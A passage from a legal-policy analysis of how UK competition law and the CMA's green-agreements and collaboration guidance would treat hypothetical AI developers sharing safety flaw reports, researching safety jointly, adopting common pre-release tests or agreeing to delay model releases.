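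Still, Macfarlanes has a point. In the WWF-UK case, the CMA did not know which suppliers the plan would affect, but it gave a view on the whole plan and used conditions to deal with the uncertainty. It could have done something similar for 3Keel, for example by assessing one typical project or naming a market share below which joint buying would not concern it. The WWF-UK plan was easier to approve because it left prices and purchasing to each company, which suggests that firms get the least help with the arrangements that worry them most.

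### Four answers in 27 months

The CMA issued these four pieces of guidance between October 2023 and January 2026, about one every seven months. The short-form process produced half as many in eleven years. All four were favourable, which may mean that the CMA is generous or that weak proposals drop out in the early discussions. The CMA does not seem to publish the number of requests it receives, so the share that succeed is unknown.

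All the answers with a known starting date took more than nine months. WWF-UK applied on 29 March 2023, while the draft policy was out for consultation, and waited almost a year. The builders' federation waited more than 13 months from its first request and over nine from its revised one. 3Keel applied before its new processes took effect in February 2025 and waited at least ten months, by which time the scheme had started. By comparison, the target for a short-form opinion was two to three months from the formal request.

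Every applicant was an organiser, and none was one of the competing businesses whose cooperation raised the main concerns. An organiser can bring a proposal that many companies will use and deal with the CMA itself, so no single competitor has to put its name to the request.

### Why climate benefits count for more

Under the fair-share condition of section 9, the CMA normally counts only benefits to consumers in the markets the agreement affects. If an agreement makes washing machines more expensive but rivers cleaner, the benefit to people who use the rivers but don't buy the machines does not count.

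Under an exception for climate change agreements, the CMA can count their climate benefits to all UK consumers. HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) describes these agreements as ones that help to combat climate change and are designed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from making, distributing or using products. If an agreement also has other environmental benefits, the exception applies only to the climate part. During the consultation, the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) asked for a clearer line between climate change agreements and other environmental agreements, since the classification greatly affects how an agreement is treated.

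According to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, the CMA singled out climate change because of the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and the UK's binding national and international commitments. Cleary Gottlieb's *Draft CMA Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023), a response to the consultation, also argued that market failures and collective action problems were preventing markets from serving consumers in line with those commitments. A company that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of a benefit that everyone shares.

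The binding commitments also make the benefits easier to measure. The CMA used the government's carbon values for both the supermarkets and the builders' merchants, and these values depend on the country having emissions targets. They estimate what it would cost to cut a tonne of emissions by the most expensive method needed to meet those targets, rather than the damage that tonne would cause. A tonne saved in one industry spares someone else that expense.

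The CMA has kept the exception narrow and does not extend it to biodiversity, even though protecting wildlife also benefits people who never buy the product concerned. The CMA cited the UN Convention on Biological Diversity in its guidance to 3Keel.

### Could the same reasoning cover catastrophic AI risk?

If the two developers held back their models until each had tested the other's, their customers might get new models later and pay more for them. If the tests prevented a catastrophe, most of the people they protected would never have been customers of either company. Under the ordinary rule, the CMA would weigh all the harm from the delay against only the small part of the benefit that went to the developers' customers.

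That is the best argument for extending the climate exception. The collective action problem is also much the same, because a developer that delays alone bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't. The potential harm is at least as large as the harm that persuaded the CMA to make the climate exception. Uncertainty should not be decisive either, because the CMA accepted that WWF-UK could not say how much of the reduction in emissions would be due to its plan, and still found the plan capable of exemption.

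The argument against is mainly about evidence. WWF-UK's figures were rough, but they had a unit, an official price and a national target behind them, and the developers could offer none of these. They would have to estimate how likely a disaster was, how much their tests reduced the chance, and what that reduction was worth, and officials would have no independent figures to check these estimates against. Almost any delay would look worthwhile if the assumed disaster were big enough. Companies that wanted less competition could exploit that, and a pause in product releases would suit them. Campaigners for other causes, from antibiotic resistance to child safety online, would have an equally good case for the same treatment.

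The first argument is convincing that benefits to people harmed by a model should count even if they were not its customers. But the second seems a strong enough reason, for now, for the CMA not to interpret its climate policy as covering AI. The CMA would need an official measure of the risk or a binding safety goal to test claims against, as it tested the one-month gain from the builders' platform. Even then, it would have to choose to create a new exception, which it has not done for wildlife.

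### What an AI policy could borrow

An AI safety agreement does not currently qualify for the open door because it is not an environmental agreement. Mayer Brown's *CMA Guidance on Environmental Agreements* (2024) notes that the CMA's guidance does not cover even the social and governance parts of companies' sustainability plans. Adding an environmental element would not help much. Two developers could ask about a joint plan to reduce their data centres' energy use, but if the agreement also included safety testing, the CMA would disregard the benefits of the testing, as it did those of the questions on bribery and workplace safety in the builders' questionnaire.

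Much of the procedure would still suit AI safety. The most useful part to copy is the promise not to fine an applicant that disclosed the relevant facts, which can be withdrawn only for the future. Developers learn about new dangers as they work, so an assurance that could be withdrawn retrospectively would be of little use to them. Early discussions would also help, as would a published list of low-risk agreements for firms that don't want to apply. A safety organisation or trade body could make the request for a group of developers, as WWF-UK did for the supermarkets. The CMA's advice to limit sensitive information to non-commercial staff or an independent third party would also apply, since testers need details of a model's failures that sales teams don't.

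For AI, the wait of about a year would need to be shorter, because developers may release several models in that time. The light-touch review would also need strengthening, because it relies on the applicant's facts and the CMA has no AI equivalent of the published emissions data it used to check the builders' claims. The CMA would probably need technical advice from a public body that can test models itself.

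## Checking a joint AI safety project before approaching the CMA

Consider three imaginary AI developers, Ashby, Barlow and Croft. They compete to sell general-purpose AI models to businesses in Britain, where all three also have staff. Their safety teams want to do four things together:

1. Share reports of flaws in their models, and results from tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning a cyberattack.
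2. Research safety methods jointly.
3. Adopt a common standard for testing models before release.
4. Delay training or releasing stronger models until all three think it is safe to go ahead.

For each plan, the companies' lawyers need to ask whether there is an agreement, what competitively sensitive information would change hands, and whether the plan would restrict competition, by object or by effect. If it would, they need to ask whether a block exemption covers it or whether it meets the section 9 conditions. The CMA expects a similar analysis from applicants for its environmental guidance, so the companies would probably need one before writing to it about safety.

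The quickest question to answer is whether there is an agreement. Both a contract and an unwritten understanding between the safety teams would count. The answers to the other questions depend more on the details, including how large the three companies are in the relevant market.

### Three ways to define the market

A market consists of the products that customers regard as interchangeable. The lawyers could define at least three markets here, and the developers' share differs in each:

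| Market in Britain | Ashby | Barlow | Croft | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI software for businesses | 5% | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| General-purpose AI models | 12% | 7% | 4% | 23% |
| AI agents that write software | 22% | 13% | 3% | 38% |

In the broadest market, the developers' combined share is below 10%, the level under which agreements are generally too small to matter. In the middle market, it is above 10% but below 25%, the ceiling in the block exemption for joint research. In the narrowest market, it is above 25%.

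The lawyers can't just choose the most convenient market definition. A business that uses an AI agent to write software is unlikely to accept a translation tool instead, and evidence that customers don't switch between the two would suggest a narrower market. If a project affects several markets, the developers must stay within the limit in each one. If coding agents form their own market and the research would improve them, the relevant market share is 38%.

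If the parties' combined market share is above 10%, the CMA does not presume that their agreement restricts competition. But they can no longer rely on having a small share, so they have to examine what effect the agreement would have.

### Sharing flaws and dangerous test results

Suppose Barlow sends the others a report that its next model, due in March, planned a working cyberattack in 14 of 50 attempts, and that repairs will take six weeks. Ashby and Croft need the method of attack so they can try it on their own models. They do not need the launch date or the repair time, which they could use to work out how long they have before a new competing model arrives. The score of 14 out of 50 is harder to classify because a model that is good at planning cyberattacks is probably good at other programming too, so a safety result can reveal how strong a rival's next product will be.

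According to the CMA, information about the future is usually more sensitive than information about the past, and details that identify a company are more sensitive than totals. Reports about models already on sale are therefore easier to justify than reports about unreleased ones.

Publishing a report removes much of the competition risk if outsiders can get it as cheaply as the companies can. Publication suits flaws the developer has already fixed, but publishing a working attack would help attackers. Waiting until the information is out of date would not help much. The European Commission has treated individual companies' data more than a year old as historic in some past cases, but by then a warning about an AI model may be useless.

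Aggregating figures solved the grocery wholesalers' problem in 2010, but it conceals less when only three companies take part. If an intermediary reports that the three found 30 serious flaws last quarter, and Ashby found 12, Ashby knows that Barlow and Croft found 18 between them. A careless remark may then reveal how many each found. The same total from ten companies would disclose far less. Totals can show which kinds of attack are spreading, but companies can't use them to repair a model.

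A better safeguard for individual warnings is an independent intermediary, which the CMA calls a trustee. Barlow would send its report to the trustee, which would remove the company's name, the launch date and the score, and pass on only the attack and any known fix. If Barlow's model needed outside testing, the trustee could send the full results only to Barlow.

Exchanging information through an intermediary can still break competition law. An intermediary that passes on sensitive information in pursuit of an anti-competitive aim can share the liability, and so can a company that foresaw this and accepted the risk. The contract should therefore state exactly what the intermediary may collect and disclose.

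Within each company, the reports should go to a "clean team", whose members take no part in commercial operations and are bound to confidentiality. A safety engineer who also helps to decide launch dates should not receive them. This may be awkward for a small developer such as Croft, where the same few people handle both safety and commercial work, which is a good reason for the trustee to remove as much as possible from the reports first.

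The companies also need a rule for accidental disclosures. If a Barlow engineer messages a friend at Croft that the March launch has slipped, and the friend reads it, the law presumes that Croft will take the news into account unless Croft publicly distances itself or reports the message to the authorities. The friend should reply that Croft does not want such information, and tell Croft's lawyers. For meetings, the CMA recommends checking the agenda in advance, keeping accurate minutes and, if someone continues a sensitive discussion after an objection, leaving in a way that makes the reason obvious.

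With these limits, the exchange would probably not restrict competition by object. The CMA gives a comparable example of lenders that pool information about customers to judge the risk of lending to them. The CMA does not consider such a database restrictive by object, but it could harm competition in practice if it covered much of the market and some competitors could not use it.

The same could happen here. A start-up that never hears about a dangerous attack may sell a less safe product than Ashby does and lose customers as a result. Membership should therefore be open on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. The developers could still require members to store dangerous material securely, since that relates to the scheme's purpose, but a minimum revenue requirement would be much harder to defend.

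The block exemption for research covers technical testing, so it might apply if the companies divide a shared testing programme among themselves. It probably does not apply if each company tests its own models and they only exchange the results, because the testing is not joint.

The developers could fall back on section 9. They could keep a record of each warning, the flaws it helped them find and how quickly they repaired those flaws, which is the sort of evidence the CMA expects. Customers who used the repaired models would be among those who benefited. The developers would also have to explain why each item of information was indispensable, which they could do for the attack method but not for the March launch date.

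### Joint research on safety methods

Much safety research may not restrict competition. The CMA generally has no objection to joint basic research, which companies do mainly to understand how something works. It also thinks research agreements rarely harm competition if each company uses the results separately, unless the agreement appreciably reduces competition to innovate. If a project does not restrict competition, exchanging sensitive information within it is also lawful, provided the exchange is necessary for the project and proportionate.

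The main danger is that companies pooling their research will stop trying to outdo each other. In one of the CMA's invented cases, two companies each have a prototype of a new electronic component and expect to launch it in about 18 months. They agree to develop only one of them, so that it reaches the market in under a year. Nobody else is working on a substitute or could do so. The CMA thinks the agreement is likely to be unlawful, because the time saved is unlikely to make up for the loss of the second product.

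Ashby and Barlow could make the same mistake. If each had nearly finished its own method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, and Barlow dropped its own to work on Ashby's, the industry would lose an independent attempt at a hard problem. They could reduce this risk by pooling data and test equipment while leaving every company free to continue its own research.

#### The conditions for the block exemption

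If the research does restrict competition, it may still be lawful under *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*. The Order covers companies that work through a joint team, hire a third party or divide the work among themselves. It also covers research that one party pays another to do. An agreement must meet the conditions that apply to it:

1. If the parties compete, or could compete within three years, in products or technologies that the research might improve or replace, their combined share of any such market must not exceed 25% when they make the agreement.
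2. If they compete to develop something new, there must be at least three comparable research efforts outside the project, or outsiders able to start one.
3. Every party must have access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use, as soon as is reasonably practicable.
4. If the parties will not exploit the results jointly, each must have access to any existing know-how of the others that it needs in order to use them.
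5. The agreement must not contain a "hardcore" restriction. Examples are fixing prices, limiting output or sales, and banning a party from doing research in an unrelated field, or in the same field after the project ends. There are some exceptions for companies that exploit the results jointly.
6. The agreement must not contain an "excluded" restriction. One example is a ban on challenging the validity of relevant UK patents after the research is complete. Another is a ban on licensing the results to outsiders, unless at least one party will exploit them in the UK.

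If an agreement breaches the last condition by including an excluded restriction, only that restriction loses the exemption, provided it can be separated from the rest of the agreement. Breaching any other condition removes the exemption from the whole agreement.

The exemption lasts as long as the research does. If the parties exploit the results jointly, it continues until seven years after the first resulting product goes on sale in the UK, and beyond that while their share stays at or below 25%. The parties may jointly exploit only results that are indispensable for the product and consist of know-how or intellectual property. The Order expires at the end of 2035. Ministers made minor amendments to it in May 2026 through *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, but these conditions did not change.

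#### Applying the numbers

The developers pass the market-share test with a 23% share if their research would improve general-purpose models, but fail it with a 38% share if the research would improve coding agents and those form a separate market.

Ownership could also affect whether the exemption applies, because the 2022 Order treats companies that a party controls, or that control it, as part of that party. If Croft's majority owner sold a general-purpose model with a 3% share, the total would rise from 23% to 26% and the exemption would be unavailable. A minority investor's sales would not count unless it controlled Croft in some other way, such as through the power to appoint most of the board.

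The signing date could also matter, because companies normally calculate their market shares from the previous calendar year's sales. If the developers sign in January 2027 rather than December 2026, they use sales figures for 2026 instead of 2025, which could be very different in such a fast-growing industry. But they must use a three-year average if the previous year does not represent their position, so signing early to use a favourable year might not work.

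The type of research can also change the market. Suppose the project will produce a tool for inspecting models, and only Ashby already sells one. If Barlow and Croft would be unlikely to enter that market within three years, the parties do not compete in it, and the 25% ceiling does not apply, even if Ashby's own share is 60%.

#### Counting the outside research efforts

A method that creates an entirely new market has no sales to measure, and neither does research with a broad aim not tied to a specific product, such as making AI systems accept being switched off. If the parties to such a project are competing to innovate, the 2022 Order requires three research efforts, or organisations capable of them, outside the project.

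Suppose two other large developers have safety programmes similar in size to those of the three companies. A university group also works on the problem, but has a small fraction of their budget and no realistic way to bring a result to market. A cloud computing company has the money, staff and past research to start a programme but has not done so. The two developers count as comparable efforts and the cloud company counts as a capable outsider, for a total of three. The university group probably does not count.

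The companies would need reliable evidence for this, such as published business plans, press releases or reports in the trade press. The CMA also accepts internal research that has a reliable basis. Safety researchers publish a lot, which may make evidence easier to find than in a more secretive field.

Open membership conflicts with the conditions for the exemption. If one of the two large developers joins before the companies sign, the number of outside efforts falls to two and the exemption fails. Under the market-share test, a new member with more than 2% of the general-purpose market would take the group over 25%. The developers may therefore want to keep the research group small while publishing its results, and let anyone who meets the security rules join the scheme for sharing flaws.

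#### Access, secrecy and projects over the limit

The access conditions may cause more trouble for safety research than for most other research. Ashby might not trust Croft's security enough to give it a method for getting dangerous answers out of a model. But if that method is among the final results, the agreement must give Croft the right to use it. The companies may charge each other for access, but not so much that they effectively prevent it. If the results work only with Ashby's secret training techniques, Ashby may have to share those too. Croft could improve its security before the project starts, or the companies could exclude the most dangerous work.

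A project that does not meet a condition of the exemption can still be lawful. In another of the CMA's cases, two makers of vehicle components combine their research on an improved part. Their combined market share is 35%, which is too high for the exemption. But three other significant manufacturers remain, products last only three to five years, and one of the major manufacturers has introduced a new version or upgrade in each of the last three years. The partners will also continue to make and sell their parts separately. The CMA thinks the project is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, and would probably meet the section 9 conditions if it did.

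The AI developers could make a similar case at 38% if they had several strong competitors that released new models often. They would still sell their own models and compete on price. The case would be much weaker if only they could build the most advanced models, even if they had many competitors for simpler ones.

The companies may later want to license a safety method to each other outside the research agreement. The 2026 Order exempts some technology licences, but only between two companies, so a three-way licence would not qualify. Competitors' combined share must not exceed 20% of the market for the products made with the technology. Ashby and Barlow would meet that limit in the general-purpose market, where their combined share is 19%. They would also have to show either that their combined share of the market for the technology itself was no more than 20% or that at least three independent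 alternatives existed.

### A common standard for testing before release

If the developers promised to use the same tests, they would have an agreement, which the Chapter I prohibition could cover. It could also cover a trade association's decision to adopt the tests for them. The developers would not need to exchange much sensitive information to write the standard, because they could discuss how to test for a danger without disclosing how their own models had performed.

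Using the standard could make later exchanges more sensitive. The CMA thinks raw data carries more risk when companies process it in a standard way. If all three developers use the same test, Ashby can tell from Barlow's score of 14 out of 50 exactly how their models compare. The developers should therefore send their results to the independent intermediary rather than to one another.

The main concern is that a standard could keep competitors out of the market. Suppose the tests cost £3 million per model. Ashby could easily pay that, but a start-up with annual sales of £10 million might have to give up. If large customers then refused to buy untested models, the standard would protect the established developers from competition, whether or not they intended it. The CMA's guidance includes a standard that competitors cannot satisfy as one of its examples.

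When lawyers assess a standard, they usually look at whether everyone affected can help write it, whether the process is transparent, whether companies are free not to follow the standard, and whether they can use it on fair terms. The three developers could invite smaller companies and customers to help write the tests, and publish the methods that are safe to disclose. They could also accept cheaper tests that provide the same assurance. A start-up might then pay £200,000 for a test suited to its smaller model.

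The standard should also be a minimum, so that Croft is free to test twice as thoroughly as the others and tell its customers about it. If the developers agreed not to test beyond the standard, or not to advertise that they had, they would stop competing on safety. Such an agreement would limit technical development and might well restrict competition by object.

The consequences of failing the standard need the most care. If no member may release a model that fails, the standard limits what the companies can sell. A more defensible rule would let each company decide whether and when to release a model, but a company whose model failed could not claim that it met the standard, and customers could judge it accordingly. This makes the standard weaker, since a reckless company could ignore the result, but a company that wants to sell to banks or hospitals may have good reason to take a failure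 seriously.

The block exemption might cover joint research to develop the tests, but it would not cover a duty to use them. If the standard restricted competition, the developers would need to meet the conditions for exemption in section 9. Their best evidence would be that the tests found faults that each company's own checks had missed and let customers compare models more easily. The benefits to customers would have to at least make up for any loss of choice, and the developers would have to show that a cheaper or voluntary test would not have achieved the same result.

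American antitrust specialists disagree about how far to trust this kind of cooperation. In a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one contributor thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns within existing US law. Another warned that industries had often used safety to justify anti-competitive standards. Both points apply in Britain. The developers will be more credible if they can show that companies outside the group helped write the tests and can afford to pass them.

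### An agreed delay

Holding back stronger models is the hardest of the four plans to defend. It is also close to what some AI company employees have called for. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg declined to join, citing liability and competition. By then, four consumers had sued four of Meta's rivals in the US over an alleged pact.

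Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

UK law treats these proposals differently. Employees petitioning a government are not companies agreeing how to compete. Companies can generally ask for legislation too, as long as they don't agree to slow down in the meantime. If Parliament made them wait, the Chapter I prohibition would not apply to what the law required. But ministers' encouragement would not protect a private agreement, and a duty under American law alone would not count as a UK legal requirement.

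A public call for competitors to slow down together is riskier. It is not an agreement in itself, but the CMA warns that companies can use public announcements to signal their intentions to competitors. Suppose Ashby's chief executive says that Ashby will delay its next model until spring if the others do the same, and Barlow and Croft then make matching statements. An enforcer could see these statements as a concerted practice. Ashby would be safer announcing that it will release the model once it passes a published set of tests, whatever its competitors do.

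#### Why it probably restricts competition by object

If the three developers agreed to delay, they would limit when customers could buy better products. That resembles a limit on output, and the CMA warns against using a research agreement to prevent or delay the launch of a product or technology. A sincere safety motive would not be a defence. The 10% threshold does not apply to restrictions by object, however broadly the lawyers define the market.

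Delaying training would be worse than delaying release. It would stop the companies from finding out what a stronger model could do, including whether it was safer. Compliance would also be hard to check without knowing how much computing power each company was using. The CMA regards information about a competitor's spare capacity as particularly likely to reduce uncertainty, so sharing these figures to enforce the delay would create a second problem. An independent inspector could keep the figures confidential, but the companies would still have agreed to restrict their technical development.

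The developers can argue that a short delay falls outside the prohibition only by showing that a harmless project would be impossible without it. If the companies had agreed to test one another's models before release, they could argue that a model has to stay unreleased until the test is finished. That might justify a ten-day wait for a ten-day test, but it would not justify waiting until everyone felt comfortable or delaying a model that nobody was testing. Even for the ten-day wait, an enforcer might reply that testing after release would be less useful but still possible.

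The research exemption would not apply to a general promise to hold back models. Such a promise involves no joint research, and a limit on output or sales is one of the hardcore restrictions.

#### The best argument under section 9

The strongest version of the plan would delay only the release of models that fail a specific test for a severe danger. An independent laboratory would run the test. The delay would end when the developer fixed the model or after 30 days, whichever came first. Each company could still train models, set its own prices and sell everything that had passed. No company would pay another to delay a release, and the other companies would not learn why a model was late.

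The developers would first have to show a real benefit. They could point to the repairs made during the delay and compare the same models before and after. A delay that only saved them money, or gave a slower company time to catch up, would not count as a benefit.

They would then have to show that customers were no worse off. Benefits to the rest of the public do not normally count, so they should start with harms to customers that the project would prevent, such as stolen data or damaged computer systems.

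Suppose a 30-day wait costs British customers £20 million in lost use of a better model, and a serious failure would cost the same customers £2 billion. The wait benefits them overall only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. A two-point reduction would be worth £40 million to them, and a half-point reduction £10 million. Nobody can yet measure such a small change in a rare risk with much confidence, and the developers have the burden of proof.

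British developers can try to argue that a project's safety benefits outweigh its harm to competition, because Section 9 allows that comparison, at least for benefits to customers. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey doubted that American law allows enforcers to weigh the two at all.

To show that the agreement was indispensable, the developers would argue that none of them could wait alone without losing customers to the others. This argument has some force, but in the case of the two component makers, the CMA counted their wish to avoid a race to market as part of the harm, even though each expected to lose heavily if it came second. The developers would need evidence from their own past decisions, such as a record of a launch that went ahead despite a safety team's objection because a competitor was about to release, and few companies would want to give a regulator that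 record.

The CMA might also ask why the companies did not leave the matter to legislation. They could answer that legislation is a poor alternative because Parliament has not passed a law, whereas their agreement could start next month. This answer supports a temporary arrangement, and it becomes weaker if the companies make no effort to get a law passed.

The last condition can conflict with the agreement's safety aim. If the developers have 23% of the market, their competitors can sell dangerous models during the wait, so the agreement may protect few people. If every leading developer joins, the wait is more likely to work, but the companies may be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The developers could argue that a month's delay for one failed model leaves them competing on everything else. They could also try to show that the danger was specific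 to their own models, so a small group was enough.

An agreement this narrow might meet section 9 if a test had found a severe and well-documented danger. That is a realistic argument for briefly holding back a particular model. The argument would be very hard to extend to an open-ended slowdown, especially in training, because the companies could not say how long the slowdown would last, what customers would gain or why every restriction was necessary. Until they have better evidence, Ashby, Barlow and Croft should each decide their own release dates.

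### One contract or several

The developers should keep any delay out of their research contract. A clause that limited their output or sales would normally be a hardcore restriction, so they would lose the block exemption for the research as well. A clause that banned them from further research after the project would have the same result.

Using separate contracts is sensible, but it would not stop the CMA from considering a connection between them, because the CMA assesses agreements in their legal and economic context. If Barlow joined the research only because Ashby had promised to postpone a launch, the promise would still be relevant, even if it were in a separate contract. When one agreement combines several kinds of cooperation, the CMA looks for its "centre of gravity", mainly by considering where the cooperation started and how fully the parties have combined each activity. This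 helps it decide which part of its guidance to follow, but does not extend the research exemption to other activities.

The AI developers could still sign a general statement of their aims first. In a CMA example, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum that sets out a shared research agenda and the rules for future projects. The memorandum does not restrict competition because it does not commit them to any specific project, but they will have to assess each project when they agree it. If the AI developers want to set up a joint company, they should also check whether it would count as a merger, as *Collaborating with other businesses* advises.

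They could then begin with the plans that need the least legal argument, which are sharing information about flaws in released models through a trustee and doing research that leaves everyone free to continue their own. The testing standard would take longer because outsiders should help to write it. For each plan, the lawyers should keep a dated record of the market shares, the outside research efforts and the reasons for each restriction. The research exemption depends on whether the companies met the thresholds on the day they made the agreement, which they may have to prove years later. If the CMA asks for information about the agreement, the companies will normally have ten working days to reply.

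## Asking the CMA for help outside the environmental field

Ashby, Barlow and Croft have a legal analysis of their plans but still have some doubts. If the project were about carbon emissions, they could ask the CMA for informal guidance. Because it is about AI safety, they can only write to the CMA's general mailbox for business collaborations.

### What the CMA offers

The CMA invited firms to write to the mailbox on 15 August 2025, in *Collaborating with other businesses*. It does not give them legal advice, which they have to get from a lawyer or a free service such as the Competition Pro Bono scheme. But it may "step in", a term it does not define, if there is evidence that uncertainty about the law is deterring businesses from a collaboration that could benefit consumers or the wider economy. It promises to consider submissions carefully and uses its published priority tests to decide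 whether to go further. The web page still carried the invitation in late November 2026.

A firm that applied for a short-form opinion needed a new legal question, but a firm that writes to the mailbox needs evidence of a problem. Ashby could ask an interesting question about market definition and still get no help if the uncertainty was not preventing anyone from acting.

The CMA is most interested in the eight priority sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy. Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026) lists these sectors, which include advanced manufacturing, defence and financial services. An AI developer belongs in the digital and technologies sector.

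The CMA has since made collaboration a larger part of its plans. In its strategy for 2026 to 2029, the CMA (2025) promised to do more to enable "legitimate, pro-growth business collaboration". Its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) repeats the commitment and invites sectors to present "concrete evidence that competition law concerns are chilling beneficial collaborations". The law firm White & Case, in *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*, took this to mean that the CMA might provide comfort or guidance.

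The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell (2026), added in *CMA Response to DCMS letter re television and advertising markets* that firms should assess their own plans before writing to the CMA, and should believe that the collaboration would have a wider benefit, "such as supporting investment, innovation and growth".

The emphasis on growth is awkward for safety work, which mainly prevents harm. The developers can fairly argue that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. But if the main benefit is fewer cyberattacks on hospitals, the developers should say so, since the original invitation covers benefits to consumers as well as to the economy.

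The plan's priorities on collaboration don't include a target for how many projects the CMA will help or say how many firms have written to it. The CMA has promised to cover its progress in its 2026 to 2027 annual report, which may include some figures.

### A promise not to investigate drug companies

The most useful model for AI developers is a prioritisation statement that the CMA issued on 17 November 2023, before the mailbox existed. In a prioritisation statement, the CMA says publicly that it will not prioritise investigating a kind of conduct it describes. This one concerned medicines that work better together, including many cancer treatments.

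A combination therapy adds a new "add-on" medicine to a "backbone" medicine that the NHS already buys, often from a different company. The add-on company usually applies for approval alone, but the health agencies judge whether the whole combination is worth its cost. The backbone's price may already take up most of what the NHS would pay for the combination. If the combination keeps patients alive longer, they also take the backbone for longer, which raises the total cost. A medicine normally has one NHS price for all its uses, so the backbone company can't lower the price for the combination without lowering it for every other use.

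The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) proposed that the backbone company should pay the add-on company a sum for each patient. Suppose the NHS would pay up to £50,000 for a course of treatment, the backbone costs £45,000 and the add-on company needs £12,000. The combination is £7,000 too expensive. If the backbone company pays the add-on company £7,000, the add-on company can charge the NHS £5,000 and still receive its £12,000. The backbone company earns less per course but may treat more patients.

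To agree on the £7,000, possible competitors have to discuss money. According to ABPI's *UK competition authority unlocks the door to more transformative combination therapies* (2023), the perceived risk of breaking competition law had deterred companies from engaging with each other. In the CMA's *Prioritisation statement on combination therapies* (2023), it undertook not to prioritise investigating the talks or the resulting agreements, on these conditions:

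1. The price that the NHS has agreed for a medicine still acts as a ceiling, and doctors still choose treatments on clinical guidance and not on price.
2. The companies negotiate in good faith, under a framework that the ABPI designed, to make a therapy available to NHS patients.
3. They exchange only public information, the items on a list in the framework, and anything else reasonably necessary to agree the payment. They never reveal a confidential NHS price, or figures from which the other company could work one out.
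4. Their agreement contains only terms that the payment needs. It does not fix the price of either medicine or extend to other joint action.
5. They stop the information from spreading further than necessary and do not use it for anything else.

The CMA expressed no view on whether this conduct is lawful, and its assurance lapses if the market features described in the first condition change. *UK CMA publishes first of its kind statement on combination therapies*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the circumstances as very limited and attributes the CMA's statement to long work and lobbying by the ABPI, its members and the health bodies. The conditions don't require companies to tell the CMA when they rely on the statement, so there may be no public record of how many have.

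AI developers would need evidence similar to the ABPI's. The ABPI estimated that since the start of 2017, half of the appraisals of cancer combinations with more than one branded medicine had ended early or resulted in rejection on cost. NHS England and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, confirmed this and told the CMA that they had looked for other solutions and found none that would work.

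But the 50% figure shows only that treatments were failing. The CMA seems to have relied on the ABPI and its members for the claim that competition law was stopping the companies from working together. This is encouraging for other industries, because the CMA was willing to accept companies' account of their own fears once public bodies had confirmed the other facts.

The CMA's reasons for thinking the talks fairly harmless are harder to apply to AI developers. A drug company that learned something useful about a competitor could not raise its price above the NHS ceiling. AI models have no such ceiling, and customers choose between them partly on price, so Ashby could act on what it learned about Barlow's next release. The developers would have to rely on their own safeguards, mainly the trustee and the clean teams.

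### Guides for universities and others

The CMA's blog post *Supporting higher education providers through beneficial collaborations* (30 May 2025) responded to the financial difficulties of British universities. It listed types of cooperation that were unlikely to cause concern, such as buying equipment together or sharing libraries, sports facilities or a data centre for AI research. It ended by inviting other industries to ask for similar help.

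Joint courses were the harder case, because students could lose choice. The CMA gave one example that might be acceptable, a course that many universities offer and that students will travel to take. It said it was still working to understand what universities had in mind.

Almost eight months later, the CMA published a fuller guide, *Collaborating with other higher education providers* (2026). It has new material on exchanging information and on research. Universities that have assessed their own plans can email the mailbox. On joint courses, the CMA repeated its earlier example almost word for word and referred readers to its general guidance. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* said the guide largely restated existing law, but described it as part of a concerted effort to remove perceived barriers.

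A guide like this would still be useful for AI. It could confirm that developers may warn each other about flaws in released models and do basic research together, and a cautious legal department might find a statement on the CMA's website more persuasive than its own lawyers' opinion. Developers should expect the CMA to treat test results from unreleased models as it treated joint courses, unless they ask a narrower question.

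Cardell also counts a September 2025 guide on recruitment and pay among the CMA's efforts to clarify the law on collaboration. The guide is mostly a warning; according to a summary, the CMA covers wage fixing and exchanges of pay information, and explains how to report suspected offences.

Cardell's letter is another kind of help. A minister wrote to the CMA about public service television on 11 December 2025 and received a ten-page reply 40 days later. The reply was quick, but the part about collaboration mostly summarised the law. Cardell wrote that it would depend on the circumstances whether broadcasters' joint projects fell under the Chapter I prohibition.

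### The CMA's statements on AI

The CMA does not appear to have published anything on safety cooperation between AI developers. Its statement of 24 November 2026 on Meta's AI agent was about consumer protection. The statement also mentioned a joint letter to ministers, dated 16 November, on the responsible development of personal AI agents. The letter came from the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which are the CMA and the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications. An earlier CMA blog post, *AI and collusion* (2026), covered the effect of algorithms on markets.

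The CMA's closest thing to a relevant policy is its April 2024 *Update Paper* on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. In it, the CMA called it essential to preserve "fully independent, competing offerings" from different developers. Ashby and Barlow can warn each other about an attack and still meet that description, but a joint promise to hold back their models would be much harder to reconcile with it.

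Enforcers elsewhere also seem to be waiting for details. A senior American official said in September 2026 that they needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The first developers to bring the CMA a well-prepared case may therefore have some influence over its approach.

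### Building the case

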